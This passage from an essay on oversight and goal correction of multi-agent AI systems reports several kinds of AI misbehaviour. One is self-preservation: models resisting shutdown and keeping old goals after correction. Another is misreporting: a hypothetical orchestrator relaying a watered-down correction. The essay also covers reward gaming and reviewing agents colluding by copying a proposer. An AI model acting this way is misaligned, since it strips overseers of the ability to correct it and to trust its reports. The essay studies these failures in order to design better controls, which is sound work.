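People can correct the whole group through an orchestrator, but its failure also affects every agent. Dochkina describes a coordinator as both a single point of control and a single point of failure. In a group of peers, no one agent's failure stops all the others, but people can't instruct the whole group through a single agent.

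Suppose each agent accepts a correction from the company 95 per cent of the time. If the workers follow the orchestrator, the whole desk changes when the orchestrator accepts the correction and keeps the old goal the other 5 per cent of the time. If the company instead has to correct five peers independently, all five accept only 77 per cent of the time, and in most of the remaining cases just one keeps the old goal. With 100 peers, the chance that all accept is below 1 per cent.

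On average, 5 per cent of the agents remain uncorrected in either design, so the choice depends on how the harm grows with the number of uncorrected agents. If each uncorrected agent does the same amount of damage, the expected damage is equal. Peers are worse if one agent can undo the others' work, for instance by restoring the old goal, whereas an orchestrator is worse if the company could tolerate one uncorrected agent but not a whole uncorrected desk. Peers might also fail together, because five copies of one model might all refuse for the same reason.

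The single place to intervene can be a file rather than an agent. If all the peers read their goal from a file that only the company can edit, people can correct a decentralised desk in one step. The company could also use ordinary software to withdraw every agent's access to the ticket system. That would stop the closures even if the agents disagreed, but it wouldn't give them a better goal.

### Whether agents accept correction

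Single agents do not always accept shutdown or a new goal. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish reported that unfinished tasks caused some leading models to resist shutdown, according to *ShutdownMod* (2026), which turns records of agents at work into shutdown tests. When Menon and colleagues rewrote agents' instructions, some models switched to the new goal and others kept pursuing the old one.

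Training or design may help agents accept changes to their goals. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to construct goals so that an agent accepts updates to them. In one experiment, a simple agent in a grid faces two possible sources of shutdown, one authorised and one not, and should disable only the unauthorised one. Another tests whether a fruit-picking agent will accept a new goal. The paper also reports that the method prevented a language model from trying to avoid being shut down for gaming its reward.

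When agents work in a group, a correction also has to be relayed accurately. An orchestrator could accept an order to stop closing unsolved tickets but tell its workers only to "please take a little more care with closures". The desk's work would then hardly change, even though no worker was resisting the company. Peers might each accept a correction and then drift back when they saw others still following the old goal.

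The message board's return in the Hugging Face incident is weak evidence about corrigibility, because OpenAI had replaced a system rather than told the agents to stop. A proper test would be to send a correction to a group of agents while they work, then measure how many received it accurately, how many acted on it, and whether they were still acting on it a day later.

### Three rings

People can't approve every change that a group of agents makes, so several proposals sort changes by level. Dochkina suggests three rings, which give people more control over decisions closer to the group's purpose. Only people control the innermost ring, which contains the mission, the values and the agents' right to decline a task. In the middle ring, which covers metrics, governance and audits, the agents propose changes and people approve them. In the outer ring, the agents set their own procedures and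 test them against alternatives.

At the support desk, the rings might work like this:

| Matter to decide | Ring | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Whether customers should have working software | Inner | People |
| Whether to measure success by open tickets | Middle | Agents propose, people approve |
| How many tickets to process in one batch | Outer | Agents |

The table puts the ticket target in the middle ring only because the company has stated a broader mission. If the mission were "reduce the number of open tickets", the same target would belong to the inner ring, where the agents may not propose changes. So a company that wants the agents to help correct its goals should write down what it ultimately wants and treat most targets as replaceable ways of measuring it. The drawback is that a broad mission leaves the agents more room for interpretation.

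Letting agents change only their procedures isn't entirely safe either, because a new procedure can alter the goal a group actually pursues, especially if the group uses a bad metric to choose it. Suppose the agents may decide how long to wait before they close a support ticket as abandoned. They test two days against ten and choose two because it leaves far fewer tickets open. Nobody has changed the mission or the metric, but the agents now drop customers who take three days to reply.

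Dochkina supports the rings with her experiment, in which groups with bounded autonomy outperformed those with nearly complete autonomy. But the groups differed in how they chose roles, and all had a fixed mission, so the result can't show who should control the mission. She calls the framework a theoretical model and suggests a live test in which agents adjust their procedures while people keep control of the mission. The test would show whether agents can manage the outer ring, but not whether anyone would notice a mistake in the inner one.

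### Ostrom's levels of rules

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities share resources that individuals are tempted to overuse. *Beyond Markets and States*, a revised version of her 2009 Nobel lecture, reports that large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and forests around the world challenge the assumption that governments always manage such resources better than their users do.

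Ostrom distinguished three levels of rules. Operational rules govern daily use of a shared resource, such as how much water a farmer may take. Collective-choice rules determine how the group selects its operational rules, and constitutional rules determine who may set the collective-choice rules, and how. People change rules at one level while treating those above as fixed. Higher rules are harder to change, which helps everyone know what to expect.

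In 2012, Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis turned Ostrom's ideas into logical rules for software agents in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*. They simulated 100 members of an institution drawing on a common resource that refilled at varying rates, while 20 outsiders could also take from it. Members could choose between a queue and equal rations. The simulation ended after 500 steps, or earlier if the resource ran out or no members were left.

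When all the members followed the rules and voted on the allocation method at every step, every institution survived to the end and the agents used 99.5 per cent of the theoretical maximum. When an outside authority chose the method instead, most institutions failed early and the agents used 39 per cent. Pitt and colleagues attribute this to the authority's slow response. The authority used the same decision process as the members but reconsidered the method only every 50 steps, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of who decided from the effect of how often they decided.

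The members needed more protection when half of them were willing to take up to 20 per cent too much and some also made honest mistakes:

| Rules in force | Resource used, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| Members vote on allocation | 38% |
| Also monitoring, with exclusion for a first offence | 50% |
| Also graduated penalties | 77% |
| Also appeals | 79% |

Excluding members for a first offence drove out many who had only made mistakes. With graduated penalties, more of them stayed and could change their behaviour. Similarly, a support company might do better to warn an agent that proposes a bad goal than to remove it at once.

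Pitt and colleagues conclude that Ostrom's principles are necessary and sufficient for lasting institutions of this kind, but their results are more mixed. Monitoring consumed resources, and when every member already complied, frequent monitoring used up the resource before step 150 in every trial. Human attention is also limited, and a company that reviews every small change may have little attention left for a doubtful change of goal.

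The simulation does not include goal correction. It defines no constitutional rules, and its members vote only on how to allocate the resource, using a simple formula based on how full the pool is and how greedy they are. The institution's aims, to last a long time with enough resources and members, never change.

Ostrom's theory also conflicts with corrigibility, because one of her principles for lasting institutions is that outside authorities don't challenge the group's control of its own affairs. The simulation meets this condition because it has no authority that could overrule the members. Farmers who share an irrigation system have a good claim to such independence, because the water is for them. But support agents work for the company and its customers, so the case for letting them govern themselves has to rest on what they know.

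### Revising the evaluator

Agents that are allowed to propose new metrics might also try to change how the group decides which proposals to keep. Wang's paper specifies how to track such changes in organisations of people and AI agents. It separates three kinds of action. A software team does ordinary work when it assigns code to a reviewer, changes its way of working when it replaces the rule for assigning reviewers, and revises the evaluator when it changes how it samples cases to judge such rules.

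The team states in advance what may change, who may change it, and the standard and period for judging the result. For each change, the team records the evidence, the downsides, the alternative it is compared with, and the conditions for reversing it. If the standard of success changes, the team reports results under the old and new standards separately. The support desk, for example, would have to show its managers both the fall in unsolved problems and the rise in open tickets.

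Wang built a small program that checks permissions and records. In one test, it let a release manager change the assignment rule but not the audit rule, which belonged to a review board. Wang then tested evaluators in a simulation with invented tasks and costs, in which an organisation chose repeatedly among three ways of working. One of the three did very well on half the tasks and very badly on the other half. An evaluator that looked mainly at the tasks it did well on could easily pick it.

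Some organisations could replace their evaluator every eight rounds. When the best way of working changed midway and evidence expired after eight rounds, they gained 0.0061 more units of value per task than organisations with a fixed, balanced evaluator. Most of this advantage came from the extra evidence they collected while comparing evaluators. When the fixed evaluator had the same evidence, the advantage fell to 0.0019, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Replacing the evaluator still helped organisations that kept all their evidence, but harmed those that kept none.

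Old evidence helped until circumstances changed. With a fixed evaluator, organisations that kept all their evidence did best in a stable environment (0.480 against 0.452 for those that started afresh each round). When the best way of working changed, they did worse (0.480 against 0.583). The support desk has evidence of this kind from its first week, when a falling ticket count still meant fewer waiting customers.

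These organisations could revise their evaluators only because nobody could change the balanced check used to decide which evaluator had done best, and the standard of success stayed the same throughout. If agents could revise that standard too, they would need another one to judge the revision. For the support desk, this chain of standards has to end with what the company wants, which only people at the company can finally settle.

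Another of Wang's simulations shows the risk of calling in a person only when agents disagree. One agent made a proposal and three others reviewed it, each with 90 per cent accuracy. When the reviewers judged independently apart from some shared errors, they unanimously approved 10 per cent of wrong proposals. When each had an 80 per cent chance of copying the proposer, they unanimously approved 60 per cent. A company that reviewed only disputed changes would miss most of the mistakes in the second case. It should also examine some unanimously approved changes, and have agents record their views before they see anyone else's.

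### How much freedom to question the goal

The case for leaving goal changes to people is strongest where the goal exists to serve them. Agents can discover that customers are unhappy, but the company has to decide how much money to spend on making them happier. Dochkina adds that a mistake in the mission spreads through the whole system. Soares and colleagues go further and consider a failure to make agents corrigible enough reason to abandon a project.

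The opposing argument is that people see too little of the work. Pitt and colleagues designed their institutions for systems that need decisions too quickly and too often for a human operator to make them. *Reflective Artificial Intelligence* (Lewis and Sarkadi, 2023) gives the example of an Amazon recruiting tool that learned from past hiring decisions and discriminated by gender for technical jobs. A human recruiter might have asked whether this was right, but the tool could not reflect on its behaviour and so could not stop or correct itself.

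Today's language models can criticise a goal if someone asks them to, which makes part of that argument less pressing. But a support agent whose instructions mention only tickets may never be asked to criticise its goal, and a manager who reads only the weekly ticket count won't think to ask.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because an agent can question a goal without being allowed to replace it. A corrigible agent must not resist or deceive people, and honestly reporting the complaints does neither. Lewis and Sarkadi compare reflection to the inner voice that Socrates described, which could hold him back from an action but didn't propose one. A support agent could similarly be allowed to object, and even to pause some of the work, while only people could choose the new goal.

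The harder disagreement is over what the agents should do if nobody answers. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) offers a useful mathematical model, which includes a measure of how much control people have lost. Every action except shutdown tends to raise this measure, slightly if the action is low-risk and a lot if it is risky or irreversible. A late shutdown can therefore be worth less than an early one.

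For the support desk, this suggests that agents waiting for an answer should keep replying to customers but stop closing disputed tickets, especially if closure deletes a customer's files. They would keep the old goal but hold off on the actions that are hardest to undo. The company would also have to decide how long a pause can last. A pause that lasts until a person responds lets one mistaken agent hold up the desk for as long as the managers are busy, but if the pause expires after a day, the closures resume even when the agent was right.
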